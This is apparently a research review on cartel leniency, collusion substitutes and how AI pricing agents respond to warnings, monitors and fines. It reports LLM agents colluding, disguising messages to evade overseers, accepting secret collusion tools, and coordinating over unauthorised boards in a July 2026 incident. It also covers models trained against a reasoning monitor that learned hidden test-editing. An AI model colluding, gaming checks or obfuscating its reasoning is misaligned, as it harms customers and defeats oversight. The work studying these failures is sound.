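Many confessions come too late to break up a cartel. *The Dynamics of Mergers among (Ex)Co-Conspirators in the Shadow of Cartel Enforcement* (Marx and Zhou, 2018) cites a study of 105 cartels that the European Commission detected. Where a member applied for leniency, the first application came after the cartel had broken down in more than three-quarters of cases, and after the Commission had raided the firms in more than half. Late confessions can still deter collusion, because a firm deciding whether to join a cartel has to consider that its partners might confess years later.

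### Counting cartels that nobody found

Researchers have lists of the cartels that authorities discovered, but to measure deterrence they need to know how many there were in total. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) addresses this by working out how the number of discoveries should change over time. If leniency improves detection, discoveries should jump when it arrives, since the number of existing cartels can't change overnight. If it also deters new cartels, discoveries should later fall because there are fewer to find.

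Miller tested this on all US cartel charges over 20 years. Discoveries peaked after the leniency programme began and then fell back, and the test results were consistent with both better detection and more deterrence.

But discoveries would also fall if cartels learned to hide, just as a detector's flags would if AI agents did. Suppose that each year 30 cartels form, the authorities discover 10 percent of existing cartels, and another 20 percent collapse unnoticed. The number of cartels settles at 100, and the authorities discover 10 a year. A leniency programme then raises the discovery rate to 20 percent, so discoveries jump to 20. The table shows three ways they could later fall to six.

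| Situation | New cartels per year | Share discovered per year | Existing cartels | Discoveries per year | Average life of discovered cartels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before leniency | 30 | 10% | 100 | 10 | 3.3 years |
| Fewer cartels form | 12 | 20% | 30 | 6 | 2.5 years |
| All cartels hide better | 30 | 5% | 120 | 6 | 4 years |
| 18 of every 30 new cartels hide perfectly | 30 | 20% of the other cartels | 120 | 6 | 2.5 years |

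Researchers can sometimes distinguish these cases by how long the discovered cartels lasted. If all cartels hide better, the ones authorities find should have lasted longer than before. They should have lasted for less time if cartels are less stable and easier to catch.

*Short and Long Run Effects of Leniency Programs on Cartel Stability* (Borrell, García and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to 243 cases from the European Commission and the Spanish competition authority. Cartels that affected only the Spanish market had no useful leniency programme until 2008, 12 years after the EU's, so the researchers could compare cartels that leniency affected with those it didn't.

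They based their predictions on a model by Harrington and Chang, in which an effective policy makes the least stable cartels collapse immediately, without the authorities finding them. The cartels that authorities discover soon afterwards come from the more stable ones that remain, so they should have lasted longer than usual. In the long run, the model allows average duration to rise or fall, because weak cartels no longer form but strong ones end sooner.

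The results are consistent with leniency deterring cartels. Cartels that formed before leniency was introduced and ended afterwards lasted about 98 percent longer than the comparison group, while those that formed under leniency lasted about 57 percent less time. Borrell and colleagues had already concluded in their 2019 article that discoveries fell because leniency destabilised and deterred cartels, "not because cartels become more secretive".

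This evidence is weaker than it looks. A cartel that lasts ten years is ten times as likely to be running on the day a programme begins as one that lasts one year. If every cartel faced the same constant risk of ending, those running on any given date would last about twice as long as the average cartel. Comparing them with cartels in general could therefore show a doubling in duration even if leniency had changed nothing. The data also leave out the longest-lived recent cartels, because one that formed in Spain after 2008 could have lasted at most ten years by 2018, when the data end.

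Even a perfect measure of duration would not rule out the case in the last row of the table, where the discovered cartels look exactly as they would under deterrence but there are four times as many cartels. Borrell and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether leniency makes undiscovered cartels more stable.

Some evidence suggests that leniency catches the weaker cartels. Carmen García, whose results appear in the 2019 article, compared Spanish firms that had belonged to a discovered cartel with firms that hadn't. Cartels in which no member applied for leniency had raised their members' revenues, while those in which a member applied had not. Members may be more willing to confess when a cartel earns them little, or the threat of a confession may have kept those cartels from charging more. If the first explanation is right, the cartels that survive leniency are the most harmful.

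Firms might even choose which of their cartels the authorities find. *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders* (Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall, 2015) models firms that collude in several products under a programme that links leniency across them. The link makes conviction more likely in the first product investigated but less likely in later ones. Firms may therefore form "sacrificial cartels" in minor products and confess to those to protect the valuable ones. This is a theoretical possibility, but it means that a rise in confessions doesn't prove that cartels are doing less harm.

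Authorities can respond to cartels that hide better by making leniency more generous. In a model by Agisilaou (2013), colluding firms can spend money to avoid detection, and the best discount for confessing is larger when avoidance is cheap. An authority that ignores this spending may set the discount too low and deter too few cartels.

Evidence from the United States is mixed. Levenstein and Suslow identified 524 cartels from charges brought between 1961 and 2013, and had enough data to analyse 247. They found that the stronger leniency policy had no significant effect on how soon cartels broke up and was only weakly associated with fewer cartels forming. They note that prosecutors' priorities determine which cartels appear in such data, and that those priorities may have changed over the half-century.

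A cartel that nobody discovers still overcharges its customers, so researchers can look for its effects in prices and profits. Dong, Massa and Zaldokas (2019), in *The effects of global leniency programs on margins and mergers*, used the fact that countries adopted leniency laws at different times between 1990 and 2012. The laws reduced affected firms' gross margins, the share of sales revenue left after the direct cost of what they sold. If cartels had hidden better and otherwise carried on as before, margins should not have fallen. This is the best reason to think that leniency reduced total harm, even though some cartels probably became harder to detect.

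### Cartels in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can also count the cartels that nobody reports. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2009), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, found that antitrust enforcement without leniency led to fewer cartels, but the cartels that formed charged higher prices. Whether customers gain depends on the size of the two changes. If enforcement prevents 30 percent of cartels and the rest overcharge by 20 percent more, the total overcharge falls to 0.7 × 1.2, or 84 percent of what it was. If the remaining cartels overcharge by 50 percent more, it rises to 105 percent.

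Many of these experiments restrict what subjects can say, for example by letting them exchange only price proposals. *The leniency rule revisited* (Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen, 2021) let subjects chat freely. Another participant played the competition authority and judged from the chat and the prices whether the subjects had formed a cartel, and innocent conversation carried no penalty. In this setting, a leniency rule made no difference to how often subjects formed cartels.

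One possible explanation is that free conversation builds the trust that leniency is meant to destroy. In the example of the two firms, a firm will confess if it thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its partner will, but not if it can persuade its partner to stay quiet and so lower that estimate to 10 percent. AI agents that negotiate in ordinary language are more like the subjects who could chat than those who could only exchange numbers. An operator who rewards agents for reporting collusion should therefore not assume that the reward will work as well as it did in experiments with restricted communication.

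### Mergers as a lawful substitute

Two competitors that merge can set their prices together without an agreement. Dong and colleagues found that firms responded to leniency laws with more mergers, which harmed the firms they supplied. Zaldokas explains in *How Effective Were Leniency Programs Globally?* that the evidence of harm is that the mergers lowered these customers' stock prices. Investors seem to have expected the customers to pay more.

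Marx and Zhou studied mergers between members of the same cartel by combining the European Commission's decisions on 151 cartels with three decades of records on mergers, acquisitions and joint ventures. Before the 1996 leniency programme, there was one such deal a year for every 40 cartels. The rate more than doubled between 1996 and June 2008, when the Commission introduced a settlement procedure that reduced fines for members that confessed late. It then fell below its pre-leniency level.

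The later fall in mergers supports the link between mergers and enforcement. Leniency creates distrust among cartel members because the first to confess does much better than the rest. The settlement procedure narrowed that gap by reducing the others' fines, which may have made merging less urgent. But the procedure began just as the 2008 financial crisis was reducing mergers of every kind. Marx and Zhou control for economic conditions, but this addresses the problem only to the extent that their measures capture the crisis.

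The deals also changed in timing. Before July 1996, nearly two-thirds took place while the firms were still colluding, whereas most later deals came after a conspirator had left its cartel, as one would expect if firms were merging to replace a cartel they had lost. Marx and Zhou don't rule out that some of these firms would have merged eventually without leniency. Almost a third of the cartels also affected the United States, where an earlier investigation might have prompted the merger.

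A merger is usually a poor replacement for a cartel. The deals in Marx and Zhou's data were concentrated in a few industries and generally included only a minority of a cartel's members. If two members of a five-firm cartel merge, four independent firms remain, and they may compete.

A merger can last indefinitely, while the American cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's data lasted about six years on average. Suppose a cartel raises prices by 20 percent for six years and a merger raises them by 5 percent permanently. If nothing else changes, the merger will have cost customers as much as the cartel after 24 years. Mergers can also lower costs, so the harm may be smaller or absent.

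Firms were replacing cartels with mergers long before leniency programmes. After the United States passed the Sherman Act in 1890, mergers followed the end of cartels in eight of the ten largest manufacturing industries examined in a study that Marx and Zhou cite. This evidence is descriptive, so other causes of the merger wave could explain part of the pattern.

Britain's experience is more informative because its cartels had been legal. The Restrictive Trade Practices Act 1956 made firms register agreements that restricted competition, and a new court struck down those it judged against the public interest. George Symeonidis, in *The Effects of Competition* (2002), could therefore identify which industries had cartels and compare them with others. Industries that lost their cartels ended up with fewer firms, and the largest firms produced a greater share of the output. Profits fell at first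 but later recovered.

Profits could have recovered even if customers were still paying less than they did under the cartel. When firms have to compete on price, some can no longer cover their fixed costs and close or sell up, and the survivors take over their sales. Britain's experience shows that an authority can stop one form of coordination and then face a more concentrated industry.

At first, some British firms gave up their price agreements but kept telling one another what they charged. These exchanges were a lawful substitute because the 1956 Act did not cover them. A second Act, in 1968, let the government make them subject to registration and court review.

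Mergers can also escape the authorities' notice. In 2001, the United States raised the deal size above which firms had to notify the authorities. Wollmann (2019) found in *Stealth Consolidation* that mergers between competitors then became more common among the deals that no longer required notification. These firms weren't necessarily former cartel members, but the result suggests that a leniency programme needs to be accompanied by merger review that includes small deals. Dong and colleagues also recommend stronger merger review.

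AI agents can't merge, but their owners could let a single agent price their competing products. A detector that reads messages between agents would then have no messages to check. This arrangement might not break the operator's rules if they prohibit only coordination among agents.

### Saying it in public

Firms that stop meeting in private can still address each other through the press or in calls with investors. According to Harrington's *Collusion in Plain Sight*, collusion is less likely to succeed this way, but if it does, a conviction is also less likely. A public statement leaves out most of the detail a cartel would settle in private, and the firm can say it was speaking to investors.

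One of Harrington's cases concerns Valassis and News America, the two American suppliers of the coupon booklets that come inside newspapers. Valassis raised its price in June 2001, but News America did not follow. Valassis lost market share and withdrew the increase. By 2004, a price war had pushed the price per page from $6 per thousand booklets to below $5.

That year, the head of Valassis told financial analysts on an earnings call that the company would return to its 2001 price and stop trying to increase its market share. News America could learn of this as easily as the analysts. The Federal Trade Commission later treated the call as an invitation to collude.

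The statement was easy to see, so the conduct was hard to prove rather than hard to observe. In *Corporate Disclosure as a Tacit Coordination Mechanism*, Bourveau, She and Žaldokas (2019) studied US listed firms from 1994 to 2012 to find out whether tougher enforcement makes such statements more common.

They first measured how much riskier secret collusion had become in each industry, using leniency laws in other countries. Many cartels are international, and a member that confesses abroad can expose its partners in the United States. They calculated each industry's exposure by adding up the shares of its 1990 sales that were imports from each country that had adopted a leniency law by the year in question. If 10 percent of an industry's sales were imports from Canada and 5 percent were imports from Japan, its exposure to these two countries would rise to 0.10 when Canada adopted its law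 and to 0.15 when Japan did.

As expected, industries with more exposure saw more cartel convictions, and their firms' profit margins, stock returns and producer prices fell. In the estimates with controls, a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure (0.072) was associated with producer prices about 6 percent below their average level.

The main question was how firms' public statements changed. A listed firm must publicly file major contracts with customers, but it can ask to black out details such as the price. The sample had 414 cases of a firm filing such contracts in a given year, and about 60 percent of them involved a request to black out details. The same rise in exposure made a request about 26 percentage points less likely, so competitors could see more of what these firms charged and who they sold to.

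The measure for a larger sample of 1,605 firms was how often executives used words such as "product" and "customer" in their opening remarks on earnings calls. These made up about 13 of every 1,000 words, and the same rise in exposure added about 0.9 per 1,000. The measure is crude because an executive can mention customers often without telling competitors anything useful.

Several other results are consistent with collusion. The changes were larger in concentrated industries, in industries with similar products, and in industries where authorities had recently convicted a cartel. When the researchers dated the law of each industry's most important trading partner four years too early, they found no effect. Firms also did not disclose more about their supplier contracts, information that would be less useful for coordinating prices.

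Finally, Bourveau and colleagues examined whether disclosing more in public helped firms' profits. They describe the fall in profitability as "very modest" for firms that disclosed more, but their estimates suggest a smaller benefit than that phrase implies. A rise in exposure of 0.072 lowered gross margins by about 5.8 percentage points in most industries, and by about 3.5 points where a firm's peers disclosed a lot about products and customers. High disclosure was associated with a loss around 40 percent smaller. The estimate measures disclosure by a firm's competitors, so it doesn't show that a firm protected its own profits by disclosing more.

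Marx (2019), in *Corporate Disclosure as a Tacit Coordination Mechanism*, a conference discussion of the paper, proposes the opposite story, in which the firms weren't colluding to begin with. Foreign leniency laws may have made collusion more attractive by lowering the fines firms expected to pay, or countries may have adopted the laws because collusion was increasing. The firms would then have started secret cartels and used the extra disclosure to help run them. The data don't show when collusion began, so they can't directly settle the order of events.

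Marx's account does not easily explain why prices and margins fell, since new cartels should have raised them, at least in the industries where they formed. Marx's other concerns are harder to dismiss. Exposure to leniency laws grew steadily over the period, so its apparent effect could partly reflect other trends, and China introduced its leniency policy in 2008, the year of the financial crisis. Bourveau and colleagues adjust for changes that affected all firms in the same year, but the crisis hurt some industries much more than others.

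Firms may also have disclosed more for reasons other than coordination. Those facing more competition may need to raise money, and so tell investors more. The results on suppliers' contracts and on margins count somewhat against this, but Bourveau and colleagues acknowledge that firms may also have been trying to attract customers. Honest firms might have disclosed more to avoid suspicion. Guilty firms might have hoped that appearing open would discourage the authorities from investigating their past. If so, this doesn't seem to have worked, because more disclosure about products was associated with a slightly higher rate of cartel convictions.

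If firms did switch to public signals, customers probably still gained. Margins fell even where competitors disclosed the most, and producer prices fell on average. Firms seem to have used public signals to recover only part of what they lost when secret collusion became riskier. In some industries they may have recovered everything, which the averages would not show.

An authority can also act against public signals without proving that anyone accepted them. In the United States, the main law against cartels requires an agreement, but the Federal Trade Commission can challenge an invitation to collude under a separate law. Harrington suggests watching for statements in which a firm says how it will respond to its rivals, recommends what they should do, or predicts what they will do. An operator of AI agents could prohibit them from publishing such statements about competitors. This would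 not stop agents from raising prices without communicating, as Fish and colleagues' agents did.

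## How AI agents respond to warnings, monitors and fines

Researchers who study AI agents can run the same market twice with the same model and mention a monitor in only one of the runs, whereas economists who study leniency programmes have to compare different firms or different years. The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same in both runs, so any difference in the results comes from what the agents experience during the run or from chance. A penalty used in training, however, changes the model itself.

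An agent that seems to collude less after a warning may have stopped colluding, or it may be hiding it. To tell which, researchers need to measure both messages and outcomes, because what agents write can differ from what they do. In the *Colosseum* audit by Nakamura and colleagues, some agents showed "collusion on paper", meaning that they planned in writing to collude but often did not follow through. They may have coordinated badly, or the actions they needed may not have been available.

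The table shows what each measure would record under three responses to a warning.

| Response to a warning | Collusion in messages | Collusion in outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Agents stop colluding | Falls | Falls |
| Agents disguise their messages | Falls | Stays the same |
| Agents keep planning but fail to carry it out | Stays the same | Falls |

An operator who reads only messages would see the same fall in collusive messages whether the agents had stopped colluding or started hiding it. The audit doesn't show which is more likely, because it varied whether two agents had a private channel, not how closely they were watched. Nakamura and colleagues also didn't directly measure whether the models realised they were being tested. This could matter even more in experiments with warnings, since an agent might take a warning as a sign of a test.

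### Telling agents that someone is watching

Researchers at Mila and IBM Research tested several warnings in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and was told to maximise long-run profit. The researchers ran each condition 20 times.

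The competitive price in this market was $1.47, and a cartel would have earned the most by charging $1.93. The first prices were within five cents of the competitive level, so any collusion had to develop from there. The researchers measured it by the profit gain:

(actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Profit gain measures firms' profits on a scale from 0, the competitive level, to 1, the monopoly level. Without a warning, each firm earned 27.36 per period on average, compared with 22.30 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly. The profit gain was therefore (27.36 − 22.30) ÷ (33.75 − 22.30), or 0.442.

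The warnings added a sentence saying the government was monitoring the agent's behaviour, its thoughts or both, to make sure it wasn't colluding. The researchers also tried each warning with instructions that hinted at collusion and with instructions that demanded it. The table gives the profit gain with its 95 percent confidence interval.

| Instructions | No warning | Behaviour monitored | Thoughts monitored | Both monitored |
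|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 0.442 ± 0.136 | 0.278 ± 0.179 | 0.439 ± 0.232 | 0.278 ± 0.148 |
| Hint at collusion | 0.323 ± 0.113 | 0.372 ± 0.190 | 0.621 ± 0.156 | 0.318 ± 0.189 |
| Demand collusion | 0.611 ± 0.095 | 0.599 ± 0.149 | 0.525 ± 0.201 | 0.593 ± 0.162 |

With the plain instructions, the estimated profit gain was more than a third lower when agents were told that someone was monitoring their behaviour. The fall was 0.16, with a margin of error of 0.22 if the runs were independent, so the true effect could be anything from a large fall to a small rise. Telling agents that someone was monitoring their thoughts made almost no difference. When the instructions demanded collusion, no warning had a clear effect.

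In one case, agents colluded more when warned. Among agents that had received a hint to collude, the profit gain nearly doubled, from 0.323 to 0.621, when the researchers added that someone was monitoring their thoughts. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large, even among nine comparisons, but there are reasons to doubt that the warning caused it. Without a warning, agents given the hint colluded less than agents not given the hint, which suggests that the 0.323 figure may have been unusually low. The increase also disappeared when the warning mentioned both thoughts and behaviour.

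These agents could not exchange messages, and the researchers measured their profits directly. Any profitable collusion would have raised the profit gain, so a fall in that measure cannot mean that the agents had hidden a profitable scheme.

A lower profit gain can mean that the agents had become worse at setting prices. When the researchers told agents to avoid collusion, the profit gain dropped to 0.188, but the average price rose from $1.67 to $1.90. When they added a definition of a cartel, the profit gain dropped to 0.013 and the price rose to $2.07. Judged by profits alone, collusion had almost disappeared, but customers were paying more than a cartel would have charged. The two warnings that lowered the profit gain under the plain instructions look more effective because average prices also fell, to $1.62 and $1.57.

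A stronger model, GPT-5.4, followed the same instructions well. Its profit gain was 0.202 by default. When told to avoid collusion, it charged almost exactly the competitive price, and its profit gain was 0.000 ± 0.041. The small model's failure may therefore reflect its limited ability more than how AI agents in general respond to rules. The researchers told GPT-5.4 to avoid collusion but did not warn it about monitoring, so this result does not show whether a threat of detection would work on it.

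### Reasoning that does not track behaviour

The researchers also had a language model read each agent's written reasoning and estimate the probability that the agent was colluding. With either the plain instructions or the hint, the estimate stayed between 34 and 36 percent regardless of the warning, even in the case where the profit gain nearly doubled.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the judge can miss changes in collusion even if the agents have not learned that someone is reading their reasoning and started to censor it. The researchers compared the model's internal activity at moments that led to more collusion with its activity at moments that led to more competition, then pushed the activity in one direction or the other while the agents were setting prices. The profit gain ranged from 0.013 to 0.781 depending on the push, while the judge's estimate stayed between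 32 and 34 percent. A panel of seven judge models did not track the change either.

Nobody had told these agents they were being monitored, so they had no evident reason to disguise anything. This model's reasoning seems to have been a poor guide to its pricing all along, so innocent-looking reasoning after a warning is evidence of neither concealment nor compliance.

### Small fines and large ones

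The "warden" that fined pricing agents in the same paper was another copy of the small model. With two firms and plain instructions, the profit gain fell from 0.442 without the warden to 0.393 with it, well within the margin of error. With three firms, it rose from 0.154 to 0.308. Across the six combinations of firm count (two or three) and instruction type, collusion was lower with the warden in three cases and higher in the other three.

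The warden had instructions to keep prices low for consumers but also to fine the firms as little as possible. In the market with two firms and plain instructions, it fined each firm roughly 1.1 per period, while each firm earned about 4.5 more than it would have under competition, so colluding was profitable even after the fines.

*Institutional AI* tested much larger fines in a market where two firms chose how much to produce of two products. In earlier experiments with this kind of market, language models had divided it up, with each firm concentrating on one product and largely leaving the other to its rival. The new experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in matched and mixed pairs, and ran each of three conditions 90 times:

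- no rules against collusion
- a written ban in the agents' instructions
- a program that checked the market data every round and could warn a firm, fine it or suspend it

Fines started at 35 percent of a firm's profit for the round and rose to 75 and then 100 percent for repeated violations. The agents also received a notice every round describing their status and how to return to good standing.

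| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

Monitoring and fines lowered the score in all six model pairings. The written ban made no reliable difference, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents scored higher with it than without it.

The contrast with the warden suggests that the size of the fine matters, as Becker's theory predicts. The comparison is not conclusive, because the two experiments also used different markets and models, and the agents in *Institutional AI* received much more guidance. The prospect of a fine also did not deter firms from the start. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, so many agents changed their behavior only after they had been punished.

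The agents' new behaviour is harder to identify because the collusion score and the fines were both based on how concentrated the market for each product was and how far each firm specialised. An agent that learned to avoid fines would therefore improve its score, whether or not customers benefited.

The concentration index is the sum of the squared market shares. If one firm sells 80 percent of a product and its rival sells 20 percent, the index is 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. Under the program's rules, firms could get relief from fines only if the index was at or below 0.65. Moving to a split of 77 and 23 percent would meet that limit. But the price in this market depends only on the total quantity, so if one firm cut its output and the other raised its own by the same amount, customers would pay the same price as before.

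The firms could also have colluded without dividing the market, by each producing the same restricted amount of both products. The program checked for quantities that stayed suspiciously close together, but such a cartel would have had a collusion score of 0.

Total profits were 16 percent lower with fines than with no rules, which may mean that the firms did more than rearrange their shares, though the fines themselves may explain part of the fall. The experiment shows that agents largely stopped dividing the market, but not whether they switched to another kind of collusion. A measure that played no part in the fines, such as the prices customers paid, would help show whether they did. The researchers acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

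### Oversight that also restricts messages

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded metal over 30 rounds. Sellers could send one message per round to all the other sellers. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price.

In the sessions with oversight, the instructions warned sellers that a new system was monitoring their messages and that anyone caught colluding would lose their trading licence. Another language model scored the messages each round. Once it gave the highest score for collusion, every seller was limited to five characters per message for the rest of the session.

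| Condition | Average trade price | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Messages, no oversight | $90.52 | 88.06 to 92.87 |
| Messages, oversight | $86.24 | 85.15 to 87.30 |
| No messages, no oversight | $87.71 | 86.18 to 89.69 |
| Messages, pressure for profit | $96.26 | 95.84 to 96.60 |
| Messages, pressure for profit, oversight | $96.16 | 95.65 to 96.55 |

Oversight lowered the average price by about $4. The overseer read only the messages, but the researchers could also see prices and the sellers' private plans, so this study could spot concealment better than most. Sellers' asking prices became lower and less alike, and their plans contained fewer signs of coordination. If the sellers had just hidden a working cartel, prices should have stayed high.

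But this doesn't show that the sellers were deterred. Despite the warning, they typically colluded openly until the overseer restricted their messages. The price under oversight was also close to the price in sessions where sellers could not send messages. Both facts fit the explanation that oversight removed the sellers' means of colluding without reducing their tendency to collude. Sessions with the warning but no limit on messages would show the effect of the warning alone.

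A few sellers adapted what they wrote. One planned to sound out the others "without signaling collusion or price fixing", and some kept trying to coordinate after the limit took effect. A monitor that relies on messages is vulnerable to such changes in wording. Kaushik and colleagues found that detection can fall faster than coordination as messages become less direct.

When the sellers were under pressure to make money, prices rose to about $96 with or without the overseer. The company's chief executive had told the agents in a message that management was tracking the average price of each agent's trades and would decommission any agent that failed to keep healthy margins. The threat of being shut down may have outweighed the threat of losing a licence.

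The high prices may not have been collusion, though. An agent whose score depends on its average price has a reason to hold out for a higher price even if it ignores the other sellers, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The sellers also made fewer trades, so their total profits were no higher than without the pressure.

### Responding to the words rather than the risk

A warning that mentions collusion both alerts the agent that it might be caught and labels the conduct as wrong. An agent might respond only to the label, in which case its good behaviour would be little evidence of how it responds to the risk of detection.

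In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in multiplayer games two secret tools: a private channel to a partner and strategic hints for working with that partner against everyone else. They told the agents that the tools were unfair to the other players. Ten of the twelve models still accepted both tools at least 98 percent of the time, often while acknowledging the unfairness.

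Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the tools every time. When the researchers described the same tools in neutral words, Claude accepted the private channel in every trial and the hints in about half. Qwen accepted the private channel in 58 percent of trials and the hints in 90 percent. The tools and the agents' goals were the same in both versions, so the refusals depended on the description.

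The two models also refused for different reasons. Qwen accepted tools that were available to all players on equal terms, while Claude refused those too. An operator who looked only at refusals of the unfair tools would have thought the models were equally good at recognising collusion.

Instructions to win also affected some models' behaviour. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints every time when its instructions told it to maximise its survival and points, but only 14 percent of the time when they didn't. It accepted the private channel every time, with or without that instruction.

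These experiments suggest that an agent that obeys a warning about collusion may still join an arrangement that nobody has described to it as collusion. They did not involve a monitor, so they do not measure deterrence. To isolate the effect of detection, researchers could keep the wording of a warning fixed and change only the stated chance of being caught. An agent that weighs the risk should collude less as that chance rises.

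### Fining agents that learn by trial and error

Before researchers tried fines on language models, they tried them on much simpler agents. A Q-learning agent keeps a table of how much each action is likely to earn in each situation and updates it after every round. It cannot read a warning, and a fine affects it only by lowering its estimate of what an action will earn.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets*, Chica and colleagues (2024) studied Q-learning agents that set prices for competing two-sided platforms, which serve two groups that need each other, such as shoppers and merchants. Without penalties, the agents reliably learned to collude tacitly, especially when each group benefited strongly from the other's presence. The researchers then penalised any platform whose price was above the market average. According to Idowu and colleagues,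 collusion fell sharply as the penalty increased and approached zero when it was large.

The agents had no messages to disguise, and the penalty applied to their prices, so it is fair to conclude that they actually colluded less. But the rule is crude, because a platform with unusually high costs could charge more than the average without colluding and would still pay the penalty.

More recently, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) proposed penalising retaliation instead of high prices in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*. They start from the idea that agents sustain collusion by punishing rivals that undercut them. Their method compares how an agent acts after its rival cooperates with how it acts after the rival defects, and penalises the agent in proportion to the difference.

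Suppose an agent can charge a high or a low price. It charges the high price 90 percent of the time after its rival has done so, but 20 percent of the time after its rival has undercut it. The difference is 0.7, so with a penalty rate of 10, the agent loses 7 from its reward. An agent that sets the same price whatever its rival did loses nothing.

Sivachandran and Paleja prove that, for two agents and under certain assumptions, a strong enough penalty leaves no stable collusive arrangement that depends on threats. When they combined the penalty with a second technique that nudges learning towards competition, collusion fell substantially in both price-setting and quantity-setting games.

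An agent would find it hard to escape this penalty for retaliation by concealment, because a threat to retaliate has little force if it never changes the agent's behaviour. But the penalty would miss some agents in Tran and Yu's experiments, which kept prices high and ignored a rival's price cut. It could also discourage ordinary competition, because in the same pricing game a firm that cares only about current profit also lowers its price when a rival does.

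It is unclear how far these results apply to language models with fixed weights. A Q-learning agent in a pricing game can only pick another price, but a language model can also change what it writes and, if it has tools, may find ways to communicate that its operator did not plan for.

### The July 2026 incident

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were meant to work in isolation, but they coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done.

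The investigators describe projects that the agents pursued collectively and technologies that they developed to communicate and coordinate.

OpenAI's agents found a way to coordinate in a setting that was supposed to keep them apart, which is strong evidence that agents can coordinate without being told to. In the auction experiment, by contrast, researchers gave the sellers a channel and watched how they used it.

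The agents' use of the board is not evidence that a detector pushed them into hiding. To show displacement, investigators would need to find that a detector had suppressed one form of collusion and that another had grown in response. These agents had no authorised channel to abandon, and they were getting around a barrier to communication rather than avoiding a monitor. Their unauthorised channel was not necessarily hidden either, since anyone who finds the board may be able to read and understand the messages.

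The investigation was not designed to settle this question, and it did not compare agents under stronger and weaker monitoring. Redwood Research says its agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the Hugging Face attack, and nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Records from before and after the boards first appeared would be more informative, especially if OpenAI changed its monitoring around that time.

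The incident also affects how to interpret the fall in auction prices under oversight. If prices fell mainly because sellers could no longer exchange full messages, the same approach would work elsewhere only while agents had no other way to communicate.

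## What happens when a detector is used in training

The sellers' weights did not change during the auction experiment, so they lost whatever they had learned about the overseer when the session ended. Training against a detector changes the weights, and every copy of the model inherits the change. The model may learn to stop the misconduct or only to hide it from the detector. Researchers have studied this mainly in single models that cheat on tasks or lie to users, and hardly at all in groups of agents that collude.

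### How a penalty changes a model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the attempts differ because it picks its words partly at random. A program scores each attempt. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats. To train against a detector, a developer can lower the score of every attempt the detector flags.

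When training penalizes attempts that the detector flags, the best-scoring attempts are those that earn the task reward without being flagged. These include both honest successes and misconduct that the detector misses. The training algorithm treats the two alike because it uses only the score. It can therefore reinforce hidden misconduct that arises by chance and scores well, even if the model doesn't know about the detector or intend to deceive anyone.

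Suppose a model works honestly in 79 percent of attempts, cheats visibly in 20 percent, and cheats in a way the detector misses in 1 percent. Cheating earns a reward of 0 if the detector flags it and 1 if it doesn't. Honest work succeeds half the time, so it earns 0.5 on average. In a rough model of training, each round multiplies the share of each behaviour by 1 plus its average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100 percent.

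| Rounds of training | Honest work | Visible cheating | Hidden cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 20% | 1% |
| 5 | 92% | 3% | 5% |
| 10 | 81% | 0.4% | 18% |
| 20 | 20% | almost 0% | 80% |

At first, the penalty cuts total cheating from 21 to 8 percent of attempts. By the tenth round, cheating is back to almost 19 percent, but the detector flags hardly any of it. Without the penalty, the model would by then be cheating in 83 percent of attempts, but hidden cheating would occur in only 4 percent. The penalty therefore reduces total cheating but increases hidden cheating.

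The result is different if the detector catches more than half of the hidden cheating. Hidden cheating gets an average reward of 1 − d, where d is the share caught, and this is less than the reward for honest work when d exceeds one half. Hidden cheating also never spreads if the model never tries it.

### OpenAI's experiment with written reasoning

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) first measured how much reading a model's written reasoning helps a monitor catch cheating. They used GPT-4o to monitor a more advanced model that OpenAI was training on coding tasks. GPT-4o caught 95 percent of cases of two widespread kinds of cheating when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions, but only 60 percent when it could read just the actions.

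The researchers then used a similar monitor while training a less advanced model. In each task, the model got a small program that failed some of its tests and earned a reward for making all the tests pass. It could edit the tests, although this was against its instructions. The researchers counted an attempt as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. This check did not affect the reward, so they could use it to measure how much cheating the monitor missed.

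In the baseline training run, the model only had to pass the tests. In the other, it also had to avoid setting off the monitor, which read only the model's reasoning.

The baseline model cheated more and more, but it wrote openly about cheating, and halfway through training the monitor caught almost every case. The penalised model cheated less and solved more tasks honestly, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's detection rate fell to nearly zero.

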